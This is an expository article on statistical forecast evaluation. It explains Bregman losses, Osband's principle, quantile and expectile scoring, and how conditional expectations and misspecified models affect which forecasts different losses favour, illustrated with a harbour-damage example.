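Statisticians mostly use the Poisson deviance for counts, such as the number of claims in a year, but it recovers the mean even when the outcome doesn't follow a Poisson distribution, as harbour damage doesn't. On a calm day the expected loss of a forecast x is x − 2 log x plus a constant, and its derivative 1 − 2/x is zero at x = 2. The expected loss is 3.22 there, against 3.61 for a forecast of 1 and 3.41 for a forecast of 3. Forecasts of 1 and 3 have the same expected squared error, 17.

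QLIKE, a popular loss for volatility forecasts, requires positive outcomes, so take the claim that costs 1 or 10 thousand euros with equal probability. The expected loss for a forecast x is 5.5/x + log x plus a constant, which is lowest at the mean of 5.5. Squared percentage error gave 1.09 for the same claim. Both losses measure relative error, so an insurer who wants to score relative errors can still recover the mean by using QLIKE. QLIKE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same factor. Forecasting half the mean adds 0.31 to the expected loss, while forecasting twice the mean adds 0.19.

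All three losses in the table belong, up to a constant factor, to a family that Patton introduced for positive quantities. The family has a parameter b, which is 2 for squared error, 1 for the Poisson deviance and 0 for QLIKE. Converting euros to cents multiplies every score by 100 to the power b, so the ranking of forecasters doesn't depend on the currency unit. Gneiting notes that the losses in this family are, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman losses for positive quantities that rescale in this way. If we rescore the volatile asset price with any of them, the statistician's forecast is optimal, so Mr. Bayes gains nothing from knowing in advance which loss will be used.

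Actuaries often arrive at these losses by assuming that claims follow a distribution such as the Gaussian, Poisson or gamma, and fitting its mean by maximum likelihood. Fissler, Merz and Wüthrich (2021) point out in *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* that this amounts to minimising a deviance that is strictly consistent for the mean. Keynes worked on the reverse problem in 1911. He asked which probability densities make the arithmetic mean of the observations the "most probable value", and derived the Bregman form.

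### Why there are no others

By Savage's theorem, Bregman losses are the only sufficiently smooth losses that are consistent for the mean. Let forecasts x and outcomes y range over an interval. Suppose that S(x, y) ≥ 0, that S(y, y) = 0, that S is continuous in x, and that its derivative with respect to x exists and is continuous in x wherever x ≠ y. Then S is consistent for the mean, relative to the distributions supported on closed and bounded subsets of the interval, if and only if it is a Bregman loss for some convex φ.

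The "only if" half requires deriving the Bregman formula from an unknown loss. Osband found a general way to do this, now known as Osband's principle. It uses an *identification function*, a function V(x, y) whose expected value is zero exactly when x is the target functional. For the mean, V(x, y) = x − y. On the 750 calm days in the harbour records, a forecast of 2 is too high by 2 on 600 days and too low by 8 on 150 days, so the errors cancel. A forecast of 3 leaves a total error of 600 × 3 − 150 × 7 = 750, or 1 per day.

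Suppose Y equals a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p, where a < b, and let x be the mean. Then

$$p\,(x-a) + (1-p)(x-b) = 0 .$$

Because S is consistent for the mean, x must also minimise the expected score. If S′ denotes the derivative of S with respect to the forecast, this means that

$$p\,S'(x,a) + (1-p)\,S'(x,b) = 0 .$$

Eliminating p from the two equations gives

$$\frac{S'(x,a)}{x-a} = \frac{S'(x,b)}{x-b} .$$

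By varying p we can put the mean anywhere between a and b, so this equation holds for every a below x and every b above x. Now keep x fixed. Changing b leaves the left side alone, so the right side can't depend on b, and in the same way the left side can't depend on a. Their common value depends on x only. Call it h(x). Then, for every y other than x,

$$S'(x,y) = h(x)\,(x-y) .$$

The derivative of the expected score is therefore h(x)(x − μ). If h were negative at some point, then by continuity it would be negative on a short interval around that point. A distribution with its mean in that interval would have a lower expected score just above the mean than at the mean, which contradicts consistency. So h is never negative.

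It remains to integrate. Choose φ with φ″ = h, which makes φ convex. Since S(y, y) = 0, integration by parts gives

$$S(x,y) = \int_y^x h(t)\,(t-y)\,dt = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x) ,$$

and this is the Bregman formula. The only thing left to choose is h, which sets how heavily errors count at each level of the forecast. It is constant for squared error and falls as 1/x² for QLIKE, so QLIKE puts far more weight on errors at low levels. A forecaster who knows the distribution can ignore h as long as the loss is strictly consistent, but with imperfect forecasts the choice matters.

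This derivation uses two-point distributions, so it doesn't cover a class that contains only distributions with a density, as a class for wind speed or asset prices might. A smaller class imposes fewer conditions and might admit more losses. Osband proved the result for classes that contain every distribution on finitely many points, and conjectured that it also holds for distributions with densities. Fissler and Ziegel doubt that the original method can show this, and they prove a version that doesn't need distributions on finitely many points. For the mean, their version requires that the class contain all mixtures of its members, that the expected score have a continuous derivative, and that for every x in the interior of the range some distributions have a mean above x and others a mean below it. The derivative of the expected score is then again h(x)(x − μ). Deriving a formula for the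 score at each single outcome also requires distributions that concentrate around that outcome, and some continuity.

Choosing a different identification function would not lead to different losses, as *Osband's Principle for Identification Functions* (2022) shows under similar conditions. Any other identification function for the mean is x − y multiplied by a function of x that is never zero, and h absorbs the extra factor.

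### Losses that depend only on the error

Most people who design an error measure start with the error d = x − y and decide how heavily to penalize it, which gives a loss of the form S(x, y) = ψ(d). Squared error is the only smooth loss of this form that recovers the mean. For such a loss, Osband's formula becomes ψ′(d) = h(x)d. Increasing x and y by the same amount leaves d unchanged, so h must be constant, and the loss is a constant multiple of d².

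Other powers of the error therefore do not recover the mean. Under the fourth power, the best forecast on a calm day in the harbour is 3.86 instead of the mean, 2, because the fourth power gives more weight to the rare large error. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it. With a threshold of 3, its best forecast on a calm day is 0.75, which is below the mean.

*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* explains why the Australian Bureau of Meteorology chose the Huber loss for its temperature forecasts. The Bureau judged that the public would prefer five errors of 1 °C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C. It also judged that the public would prefer a 9 °C error and a perfect forecast to errors of 8 °C and 4 °C. Absolute error ranks the first pair wrongly and squared error ranks the second pair wrongly (81 against 80), but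 the Huber loss with a threshold of 3 °C ranks both correctly. The Bureau had no policy on which functional its forecasters should report, but by choosing this loss it in effect chose one, a compromise between the median and the mean.

Squared error is also the only symmetric Bregman loss, up to a constant factor. Symmetry means that forecasting 2 when the outcome is 5 costs as much as forecasting 5 when the outcome is 2. Setting S(x, y) = S(y, x) in the Bregman formula gives

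$$2\,[\phi(y)-\phi(x)] = [\phi'(x)+\phi'(y)]\,(y-x) .$$

Differentiating with respect to y and rearranging gives φ′(x) = φ′(y) − φ″(y)(y − x). For a fixed y, the right side is a straight line in x, so φ is quadratic, which leaves only multiples of squared error.

### Yes-or-no events

For a yes-or-no event the mean is the probability p of a yes, and the variance decomposition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2 ,$$

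so squared error recovers a probability from outcomes that are only ever 0 or 1. This is the Brier score, which the Australian Bureau used to compare its meteorologists' rain probabilities with those of an automated system. Absolute error would be a poor substitute. Its expected value is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, a straight line in x, so the best forecast is always 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. A forecaster who believed in a 30% chance of rain would do best to say 0%.

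Other Bregman losses also work here. With φ(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. This is the logarithmic score, and like the Brier score it is strictly proper for yes-or-no events.

### Quantiles and expectiles

We can also apply Osband's principle to other functionals by multiplying an identification function by some h(x) ≥ 0 and integrating. The results for quantiles and expectiles closely parallel Savage's theorem, with similar smoothness conditions. In the table, **1**(x ≥ y) is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g is a nondecreasing function.

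| Functional | Identification function | Consistent losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $x-y$ | $\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$ |
| α-quantile | $\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)-\alpha$ | $(\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)-\alpha)\,(g(x)-g(y))$ |
| τ-expectile | $\lvert\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)-\tau\rvert\,(x-y)$ | $\lvert\mathbf{1}(x\ge y)-\tau\rvert\,(\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x))$ |

With g(x) = x, the quantile loss is the *pinball loss*, which is 1 − α per unit when the forecast is too high and α per unit when it is too low. For α = 0.9, the expected pinball loss on a calm day in the harbour is 1.8 − 0.1x for a forecast x between 0 and 10, so the best forecast is 10. At α = 1/2, the pinball loss is half the absolute error and gives the median. The pinball loss requires a finite mean, but a quantile loss with a bounded, strictly increasing g does not, so quantiles are elicitable even for distributions whose mean is infinite,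 provided the quantile is unique or we count all its values as correct.

The τ-expectile is what squared error recovers if forecasts that are too low cost τ times the squared error and forecasts that are too high cost 1 − τ times the squared error. Newey and Powell introduced it in 1987 as the number x that solves

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Y-x,0)] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(x-Y,0)] .$$

At τ = 1/2 the expectile is the mean. On the calm day with τ = 0.9, the equation is 0.9 × 0.2(10 − x) = 0.1 × 0.8x, which gives x ≈ 6.9. Like the mean and unlike a quantile, an expectile takes the size of the damage into account. It rises smoothly from 0 to 10 as τ goes from 0 to 1, whereas the quantile jumps from 0 to 10 at α = 0.8.

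### Several quantities at once

A forecast of the wind has two components, one towards the east and one towards the north. For vectors, the Bregman formula replaces the slope of φ with its gradient:

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \langle \nabla\phi(x),\, y-x\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The one-line proof still works. Taking φ to be the squared length of the vector gives the squared distance between forecast and outcome.

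Banerjee, Guo and Wang proved the converse in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005). They showed that, under mild conditions, if the mean minimises the expected loss for every random variable, the loss must be a Bregman loss. Their conditions include continuous second derivatives with respect to the outcome, while an earlier proof by Osband and Reichelstein required a continuous first derivative with respect to the forecast. Gneiting called unifying and strengthening these results a challenging open problem.

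Squared error has more alternatives in two dimensions than in one. If d₁ and d₂ are the errors in the two wind components, φ(x) = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² gives the loss d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂². This loss is symmetric, depends only on the errors and is strictly consistent for the mean, but it is larger when the two errors have the same sign than when errors of the same sizes have opposite signs. An evaluator can therefore penalize such combinations more heavily without changing the target. This isn't possible when the target is a vector of different quantiles of one quantity, such as its median and its 0.9-quantile. Fissler and Ziegel show that, on a rich enough class of distributions, every strictly consistent loss for such a vector is a sum of separate losses, one for each quantile.

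## From the mean of one distribution to a conditional expectation

So far the forecaster has faced one distribution and picked one number. A forecaster who sees the weather X before forecasting instead picks a function g, and forecasts g(x) when X takes the value x. Under squared error, the single best choice of g(X) is still a mean, now the conditional mean m(X), and the proof again splits the error into two parts.

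### Splitting the error at the conditional mean

The proof uses the *tower property*: the average of the conditional averages is the overall average, or E[Z] = E[E[Z | X]] for any Z with a finite mean. In the harbour, the conditional means of 2 and 6, weighted by their probabilities, average to the overall mean of 3.

Let Y and g(X) have finite variance. Write the error as Y − g(X) = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − g(X)), square it and average:

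$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g(X))^2 = \mathbb{E}(Y-m(X))^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-m(X))(m(X)-g(X))] + \mathbb{E}(m(X)-g(X))^2 .$$

To see that the middle term vanishes, look only at days with a particular value of X. On those days m(X) − g(X) is a fixed number, so it comes out of the average, and what remains is the average of Y − m(X). That average is zero, because m(X) is by definition the mean of Y on those days. The product therefore averages to zero for every value of X, and by the tower property it averages to zero overall. Similarly, the average of (Y − m(X))² on those days is the conditional variance Var(Y | X). This leaves

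$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g(X))^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X) + \mathbb{E}(m(X)-g(X))^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on g. It is zero when g(X) = m(X) with probability one, and positive otherwise.

In the harbour, the variance of the damage is 16 on a calm day and 24 on a stormy day, so the first term is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 24 = 18. The three forecasting rules from the beginning differ only in the second term.

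| Forecasting rule | Average conditional variance | Squared distance from m(X) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 if calm, 6 if stormy | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 3 always | 18 | 0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3² = 3 | 21 |
| 0 if calm, 10 if stormy | 18 | 0.75 × 2² + 0.25 × 4² = 7 | 25 |

The constant forecast 3 is the mean of m(X), so its expected squared error is higher than the conditional mean's by the variance of m(X), which is 3. A forecaster who looks out of the window and forecasts m(X) avoids this extra error.

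The other 18 points are noise that no forecaster who knows only the weather can remove. A longer record or a larger program doesn't help, because the damage still varies between days with the same weather. Someone who also knew which boats were in the harbour might get the loss below 18, so the irreducible part of the loss depends on the forecaster's information set and is not a fixed property of the damage.

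This makes a program's loss hard to interpret. If its expected squared error is 18.2, it is very close to the conditional mean, but nobody can tell without knowing that the minimum is 18. Two independent outcomes Y and Y′ for the same value of X would settle the matter. Given X, the two errors are independent and each averages m(X) − g(X), so

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g(X))(Y'-g(X))] = \mathbb{E}(m(X)-g(X))^2 ,$$

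and the noise drops out. For the constant forecast this product averages 3. Yesterday's storm happened only once, but a simulator can run the same day twice.

### Conditional expectation as a projection

The decomposition is also Pythagoras' theorem. Random variables with finite variance can be treated as vectors, with E[UV] as the inner product of U and V and E[U²] as the squared length of U. U and V are orthogonal if E[UV] = 0. The possible forecasts g(X) form a subspace, since sums and multiples of functions of X are also functions of X. The outcome Y usually lies outside that subspace, and m(X) is the point in it closest to Y, the *orthogonal projection* of Y. With g(X) = 3, the points Y, m(X) and g(X) form a right-angled triangle whose squared side lengths are 18, 3 and 21.

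Orthogonality here means that the error of the conditional mean is orthogonal to everything the forecaster could compute from X:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-m(X))\,h(X)] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[h(X)^2] < \infty .$$

This is the first-order condition for the minimum. If we nudge the forecast from m(X) to m(X) + t h(X), the expected squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-m(X))^2 - 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-m(X))\,h(X)] + t^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(X)^2] .$$

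If the expectation in the middle were not zero, a small t of the same sign would lower the error, and m(X) would not be the minimum. Setting h to 1 on a set of days the forecaster can recognise and 0 elsewhere gives the general definition of conditional expectation. For this reason, Antunes, Saporito and Jaimungal (2025), in *Deep Learning and Elicitability for McKean-Vlasov FBSDEs with Common Noise*, treat "elicitability of the mean" and the projection view as equivalent. They need conditional expectations to solve equations for large populations subject to shared shocks. They find these expectations by minimising squared error over all square-integrable variables that depend only on the information available at the time.

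The condition has to hold for every h. The constant forecast 3 satisfies it for h = 1, since its error averages zero over all days, but it is too low by 3 on stormy days. In some models, h = 1 doesn't rule out any of the candidate forecasts. *Characterizing M-estimators* (Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel, 2022) gives the example of a linear model whose features have mean zero. With one feature, E[Y | X] = θ₀X, and the forecast θX has an average error of zero for every slope θ. With h(X) = X, the average of the error times h(X) is (θ₀ − θ)E[X²], which is zero only when θ = θ₀.

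This geometry is specific to squared error, so other functionals need a different argument. The median, for example, minimises expected absolute error, which doesn't come from an inner product.

### The theorem for any elicitable functional

The argument for other functionals is simpler than the geometry: solve the problem separately for each value of X, then average.

Let S be a nonnegative scoring function that is strictly consistent for T relative to a class $\mathcal{F}$. Suppose the conditional distribution of Y given X = x belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ for almost every x, and write t(x) for the value of T at that distribution. If t is measurable and E S(t(X), Y) is finite, then

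$$\mathbb{E}\,S(t(X),Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,S(g(X),Y) \quad \text{for every measurable } g,$$

with equality only if g(X) = t(X) with probability one.

For the proof, fix x and let D(x) be the expected score of the forecast g(x) on days with X = x, minus that of t(x). On those days the outcome has a single distribution and the forecast is a single number, so strict consistency gives D(x) ≥ 0, with equality only if g(x) = t(x). Averaging over X gives the inequality. If the two sides are equal, D(X) has mean zero. Since D(X) is never negative, it is then zero with probability one, and so g(X) = t(X) with probability one. Holzmann and Eulert prove the theorem in this way for an arbitrary information set, replacing g(X) with any variable measurable with respect to that set.

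For the mean, the theorem says that any strictly consistent Bregman loss, such as the Poisson deviance, does the same job as squared error.

It also shows that multiplying the score by a positive weight w(X) leaves the best forecast unchanged, as long as the weighted minimum is finite. The weight multiplies D(x) by w(x), which changes neither its sign nor where it is zero. An insurer can therefore count errors on large firms ten times as heavily and still recover the conditional mean. Weights that depend on the outcome, like the one in squared percentage error, do change the target.

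### What goes wrong without each premise

The class $\mathcal{F}$ has to contain the conditional distributions, not just the overall one. For example, the score (x − y²)² elicits the variance of distributions with mean zero. Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability and, given X, Y is 3X + 1 or 3X − 1 with equal probability. Y has mean zero overall, but its conditional mean is 3 or −3, so the score recovers E[Y² | X] = 10 instead of the conditional variance, which is 1.

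The minimum expected score has to be finite. For a single distribution this is no extra requirement, because an infinite expected score can't be strictly smaller than another one, as *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Pesenti, 2022) notes. But averaging over X can make the minimum infinite. Let X exceed x with probability 1/x² for every x ≥ 1, and let Y be X or −X with equal probability. The conditional mean is 0, and the expected squared error given X is X² + g(X)², which is finite for every value of X and lowest at g(X) = 0. Its average over X is infinite for every g because E[X²] is infinite, so forecasts of 0 and 1,000 have the same expected loss. If we weight the squared error by 1/X², the expected loss becomes 1 + E[g(X)²/X²], and 0 is again the only best forecast.

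The ideal forecast t has to be a measurable function, or its expected score isn't defined. Fissler and Holzmann prove that t is measurable for elicitable functionals whose expected score is continuous, falls until it reaches the minimum and rises afterwards. Under those conditions, t(x) is above a number a exactly when some rational number b > a has a lower expected score than a. There are only countably many rational numbers to check, and each comparison depends on x in a measurable way.

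The forecast g(X) must also use only X. A forecaster who could see the damage would score 0 instead of 18. People accidentally break this rule when their data set includes something recorded after the event, such as a repair invoice. The program then estimates the mean damage given the invoice, which is useless for forecasting before the storm.

Finally, g must be able to take any value at each x, because the proof relies on choosing the best number for each x separately. If g has to be constant, minimizing squared error gives 3, which is wrong on both calm and stormy days. *Risk Budgeting Allocation for Dynamic Risk Measures* (Pesenti, Jaimungal and colleagues, 2023) states its results for all functions of X but then uses neural networks, which can represent only some of them. A flexible network may come close to t, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that.

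### Conditional quantiles

With the pinball loss, the theorem gives conditional quantiles. Suppose the damage on a day with wind force x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2x. Minimising squared error over single pairs of wind and damage gives the conditional mean, x. Minimising the pinball loss with α = 0.9 over the same pairs gives 1.8x, the level that damage stays below on 90% of days with that wind.

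Orthogonality has a counterpart here. With the identification function V of any functional in place of the error, Dimitriadis and colleagues use the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[\,V(t(X),Y)\,h(X)\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every suitable } h .$$

For the 0.9-quantile of a continuous outcome, this means the outcome stays below the forecast on 90% of the days in any set the forecaster can recognise. A forecast that is above the outcome on 90% of days over the whole year, but on 99% of calm days and 63% of stormy days, is not the conditional quantile.

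Quantiles need not be unique. In the original harbour example, damage is 0 on exactly 80% of calm days, so every number from 0 to 10 is a 0.8-quantile. Holzmann and Eulert exclude such cases by assuming that every distribution function is strictly increasing. Without that assumption, a minimiser can take any of the valid quantiles at each x, because they all give the same expected loss.

Conditional quantiles also don't average to the overall quantile. The conditional medians of the harbour damage, 0 and 10, average 2.5 over all days, while the overall median is 0. The tower property still applies to the expected score, which is an average for any functional, and the proof uses the property only there.

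How close is a forecast to the conditional quantile if its expected loss is close to the minimum? For squared error, the excess loss is exactly the mean squared distance from m(X). For the pinball loss it depends on how many outcomes fall near the quantile. On a day with X = x, the excess loss of a forecast q is

$$\int_{t(x)}^{q} (F_x(u)-\alpha)\,du ,$$

where F_x is the conditional distribution function. If the conditional density is at least c between t(x) and q, this is at least c(q − t(x))²/2. The mean squared distance from the conditional quantile is then at most 2/c times the excess loss, a bound of the kind that *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) uses. In the wind example the density is 1/(2x), so the same miss costs less on windier days. If hardly any outcomes fall near the quantile, a forecast can be far off at almost no cost.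 *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) studies this problem through a function that measures how well an approximate minimiser approximates the exact ones.

The value of information also depends on the functional. Fissler and Pesenti measure this value as the fraction by which learning X reduces the forecaster's minimum expected score. For squared error, this fraction is the *Sobol index*, a standard tool for identifying which model inputs matter.

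| Target in the harbour | Best score without the weather | Best score with the weather | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (squared error) | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| Median (absolute error) | 3 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 0.9-quantile (pinball loss) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0% |

A storm triples the chance of damage, but knowing the weather doesn't help someone forecast the 0.9-quantile, which is 10 on both kinds of day. A reduction of zero therefore means only that X doesn't change this functional, not that X and Y are independent.

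### Why one outcome per value of X can be enough

The theorem is about expected scores, which nobody observes. A program has only a finite list of pairs (x, y), which it could memorise. If each x appears once, the program has to learn about m(x) from other values of X.

We can estimate a conditional mean m(x) from one outcome per observation if m changes little between neighbouring values of x. Suppose X is a wind measurement spread evenly between 0 and 1, and damage is 10 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so that m(x) = 10x. With 1,000 days of data, we can estimate m(0.5) = 5 by averaging the damage over the roughly 100 days with X between 0.45 and 0.55. Each outcome has a standard deviation of about 5, so the average has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The conditional means in this window run from 4.5 to 5.5. With 100,000 days, we can shrink the window to between 0.495 and 0.505 and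 still average about 1,000 outcomes. The standard deviation of the average falls to 0.16, and the conditional means in the window differ by at most 0.1. More data therefore reduces both sources of error, even though each day still has only one outcome.

Minimising squared error with one constant forecast per window gives these averages. A straight line or a neural network also uses outcomes at more distant values of X, which improves the estimate of m if the model's shape suits m but can distort it otherwise. If neighbouring values had unrelated means, as they might if X were a claim's serial number, no method could learn m from one outcome per value. When values of X repeat, there is no need to combine outcomes from different values. Dimitriadis and colleagues mention categorical features as a case where one can minimise the loss separately for each value.

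Programs that learn from simulations rely on the same sharing. In *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022) set out to update a state's estimated risk from a single realisation of the costs that follow it, without simulating that state again.

The theorem determines g only with probability one, so changing g on a set of X values with probability zero doesn't change the expected loss. If the harbour had only calm days, predicting 6 or 6 million for stormy days would give the same expected loss. A trained program would still produce some number for a storm, but that number would depend on the program's form and training procedure, because the loss doesn't determine it.

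Rare values of X cause nearly the same problem. If one day in a thousand has a hurricane, and the forecast on those days is off by 10, the expected squared error rises by 0.001 × 10² = 0.1, which would go unnoticed next to 18 points of noise. Giving hurricane days more weight, or simulating more of them, makes the error visible without changing the conditional expectation, because both methods weight the data by a function of X alone.

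### Which losses give a consistent regression

Statisticians usually fit a model with a few parameters, such as a line, by minimising the average loss over the data. They call the result an *M-estimator*. It is consistent if it approaches the true parameter as the data grow (a different meaning from "consistent" as applied to a loss). Apart from technical conditions, this requires that the true parameter has a strictly lower expected loss than every other parameter. Dimitriadis and colleagues ask which losses guarantee that.

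They assume that the model is correct, meaning that for exactly one parameter θ₀ the model's forecast equals t(X) with probability one. If the loss is strictly consistent for T, then by the theorem above every other parameter has a higher expected loss, because its forecast differs from t(X) with positive probability. Statisticians already knew this implication well.

The converse is new. Suppose a loss ranks the true parameter at least as high as any other for every data-generating process in some collection. Then, under two conditions, the loss must be consistent for T. First, the collection must be closed under restricting X. For example, if it includes the incomes of all graduates, it also includes the incomes of those who graduated at most five years ago, with the same true parameter. Second, we must be able to move the forecast at each x to any possible value by changing the parameter,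 with the expected loss changing continuously.

The restriction condition ensures that calm days cannot hide an error on stormy days. Without it, a wrong parameter could have a lower expected loss than the true one on stormy days but a higher expected loss overall, because there are more calm days. With it, we can restrict the data to storms, where the wrong parameter would have the lower expected loss, contradicting the assumption. The true parameter's expected loss must therefore be no higher than any other parameter's at almost every x. Since the model can produce any forecast at x, the true value of T must have an expected loss no higher than any other number's there, which is the definition of consistency.

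The converse direction of the theorem doesn't preserve strictness and gives only ordinary consistency. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) and the introduction of *Characterizing M-estimators*, however, both restate the result as an equivalence between the strict versions. The difference matters little in practice, because the families of consistent and strictly consistent losses are nearly the same. For the mean, they differ only in whether φ must be strictly convex.

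A loss that reliably fits conditional means must therefore be a Bregman loss, provided the conditional distributions are varied enough. If they were all symmetric, absolute error would also work. The converse also matters for functionals with no strictly consistent loss, such as the conditional expected shortfall (the mean of the worst outcomes). Econometricians had argued informally that M-estimators could not estimate it on its own, and Dimitriadis and colleagues gave the first formal argument that this is essentially impossible.

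## What the loss recovers when the model or the information is limited

The guarantee for M-estimators assumes that a single parameter value gives the correct forecast at every X, a condition few real models meet. If none of the model's possible forecasts equals the conditional mean, there is still a best forecast under each strictly consistent loss, but it can differ from one loss to another.

### One line, three slopes

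Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y be a nonnegative cost with conditional mean x². An analyst fits a line through the origin, g(x) = bx. No slope b makes the line equal x² over the whole interval, so minimizing the expected squared error can only give an approximation to the conditional mean.

By Osband's principle, the derivative of a Bregman loss at a forecast g is φ″(g)(g − y). In the words of *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026), the weight φ″ describes the "local geometry" of the loss. Here the forecast is bX, so the chain rule adds a factor X, and the best slope satisfies

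$$\mathbb{E}[\,\phi''(bX)\,(bX-Y)\,X\,] = 0 .$$

Since E[Y | X] = X², we can replace Y with X². The first three moments of X are E[X] = 1/2, E[X²] = 1/3 and E[X³] = 1/4.

| Loss | φ″(g) | Condition | Best slope | Slope computed from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | b/3 = 1/4 | 3/4 | sum of XY / sum of X² |
| Poisson deviance | 1/g | b/2 = 1/3 | 2/3 | sum of Y / sum of X |
| QLIKE | 1/g² | b = 1/2 | 1/2 | average of Y/X |

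(QLIKE contains log y, which is undefined for a cost of zero, so Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, drop the term φ(y).)

More data won't make the three slopes agree. A line with slope b is too high where x is below b and too low where x is above b. At x = 0.1 the true mean is 0.01, and slopes of 1/2 and 3/4 give 0.05 and 0.075. At x = 1 the true mean is 1, and they give 0.5 and 0.75. Every strictly consistent loss for the mean therefore gives the lower slope a smaller expected loss at x = 0.1 and the higher slope a smaller expected loss at x = 1. This follows from *order-sensitivity*, which means that if two forecasts err on the same side, the closer one has the lower expected loss. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2017) explains that this property holds for most single-valued functionals. The losses differ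 in how much weight they give an error at x = 0.1 compared with one at x = 1.

The difference can be expensive. The average cost is 1/3, while the average forecasts are 3/8, 1/3 and 1/4. An insurer charging these forecasts as premiums would collect 12.5% too much under squared error and 25% too little under QLIKE. Only the Poisson line has what Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, calls global unbiasedness, meaning that expected premiums equal expected losses. (With an intercept in the model, squared error would have it too.)

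The fitted slope also depends on the distribution of X. If X has density 2x, which makes large values more common, the slopes become 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. The density and the weight φ″ enter the condition only through their product, so the Poisson deviance with density 2x gives the same slope as squared error with a uniform X. Simulating extra hurricane days was harmless when g could be any function, but with a limited model it changes the fitted forecasts on all the other days.

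Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, works out a similar case with an intercept. In this example, Y is X² plus noise, X is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and the loss is a Bregman loss with φ″(g) proportional to exp(ag). When a = 0, the loss is squared error and the best line is 2x. The line flattens to x + 0.75 for a = −0.5 and steepens to 4x − 3 for a = 0.25. If X has mean 0 instead, the best line is flat and the same for all three values of a.

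All strictly consistent Bregman losses give the same constant forecast, c = E[Y] = 1/3, because the weight φ″(c) is the same on every day and drops out of the condition. They also give the same forecasts for a model with a separate constant for each of several fixed groups. Adding an x² term to the line ends the disagreement too, because the model then contains the true conditional mean. A constant model doesn't contain it, but the losses still give the same answer because 1/3 is the correct conditional mean for somebody who cannot see X.

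### Correct forecasts from different information

So limited information does less harm than a limited model. To see its effect, suppose that only the fishing fleet can be damaged in the harbour, and that the fleet is away one day in five, whatever the weather. When the fleet is in, the chance of damage is 0.25 on a calm day and 0.75 on a stormy one, so the overall chances are still 0.2 on calm days and 0.6 on stormy ones. The table compares four forecasters who each report the correct conditional mean given what they know.

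| The forecaster knows | Forecasts | Expected squared error | Expected Poisson deviance (halved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 21 | 3.61 |
| The weather | 2 or 6 | 18 | 3.18 |
| Whether the fleet is in | 0 or 3.75 | 18.75 | 2.94 |
| Both | 0, 2.5 or 7.5 | 15 | 2.51 |

The damage averages 3.75 on days when the third forecaster predicts 3.75, and 6 on days when the second predicts 6. Krüger and Ziegel call a forecast *auto-calibrated* when E[Y | forecast] equals the forecast. All four forecasters pass that test, including the one who knows nothing, so passing it is little evidence of how useful a forecast is.

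If one forecaster's information set contains another's and both report the correct functional, the better-informed forecaster's expected score is at least as low under every consistent loss. Holzmann and Eulert prove this for any elicitable functional. It also follows from the theorem for conditional functionals, because any forecast the less informed forecaster could make is also available to the better-informed one and is therefore one of the candidates g in that theorem.

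Regulators traditionally check whether a bank's risk forecasts are correct, for instance whether losses exceed the forecast 0.99-quantile on about 1% of days. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, point out that such checks can be insensitive to how much information a forecast uses. They propose adding comparisons based on strictly consistent scores, which favour a bank that correctly accounts for more risk factors.

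Neither the weather forecaster nor the fleet forecaster knows everything the other does, and here the ranking depends on the loss. The weather forecaster is ahead under squared error and the fleet forecaster under the Poisson deviance. For an auto-calibrated forecast f, the term φ′(f)(Y − f) in the Bregman loss averages to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(f,Y) = \mathbb{E}\,\phi(Y) - \mathbb{E}\,\phi(f) .$$

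The forecast with the larger E[φ(f)] therefore has the lower expected loss. With φ(y) = y², that is the forecast with the larger variance, which is the weather forecaster's (3, against 2.25 for the fleet forecaster's). With φ(y) = y log y, the fleet forecaster has the lower expected loss.

One auto-calibrated forecast beats another under every Bregman loss exactly when its E[φ(f)] is at least as large for every convex φ. Krüger and Ziegel show that one forecast can beat another in this way even if neither information set contains the other. Suppose Y is the sum of four independent shocks with mean zero and the same distribution. A forecaster who sees the first two shocks beats one who sees only the third under every Bregman loss.

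### When the ranking can reverse

Patton gives three conditions that together guarantee that squared error and every other Bregman loss rank two forecasters the same way. One forecaster's information set must contain the other's, both models must be correct for the information they use, and neither model may contain estimation error. Patton proves similar results for quantiles and for forecasts of whole distributions. If any one condition fails, the ranking can depend on the loss.

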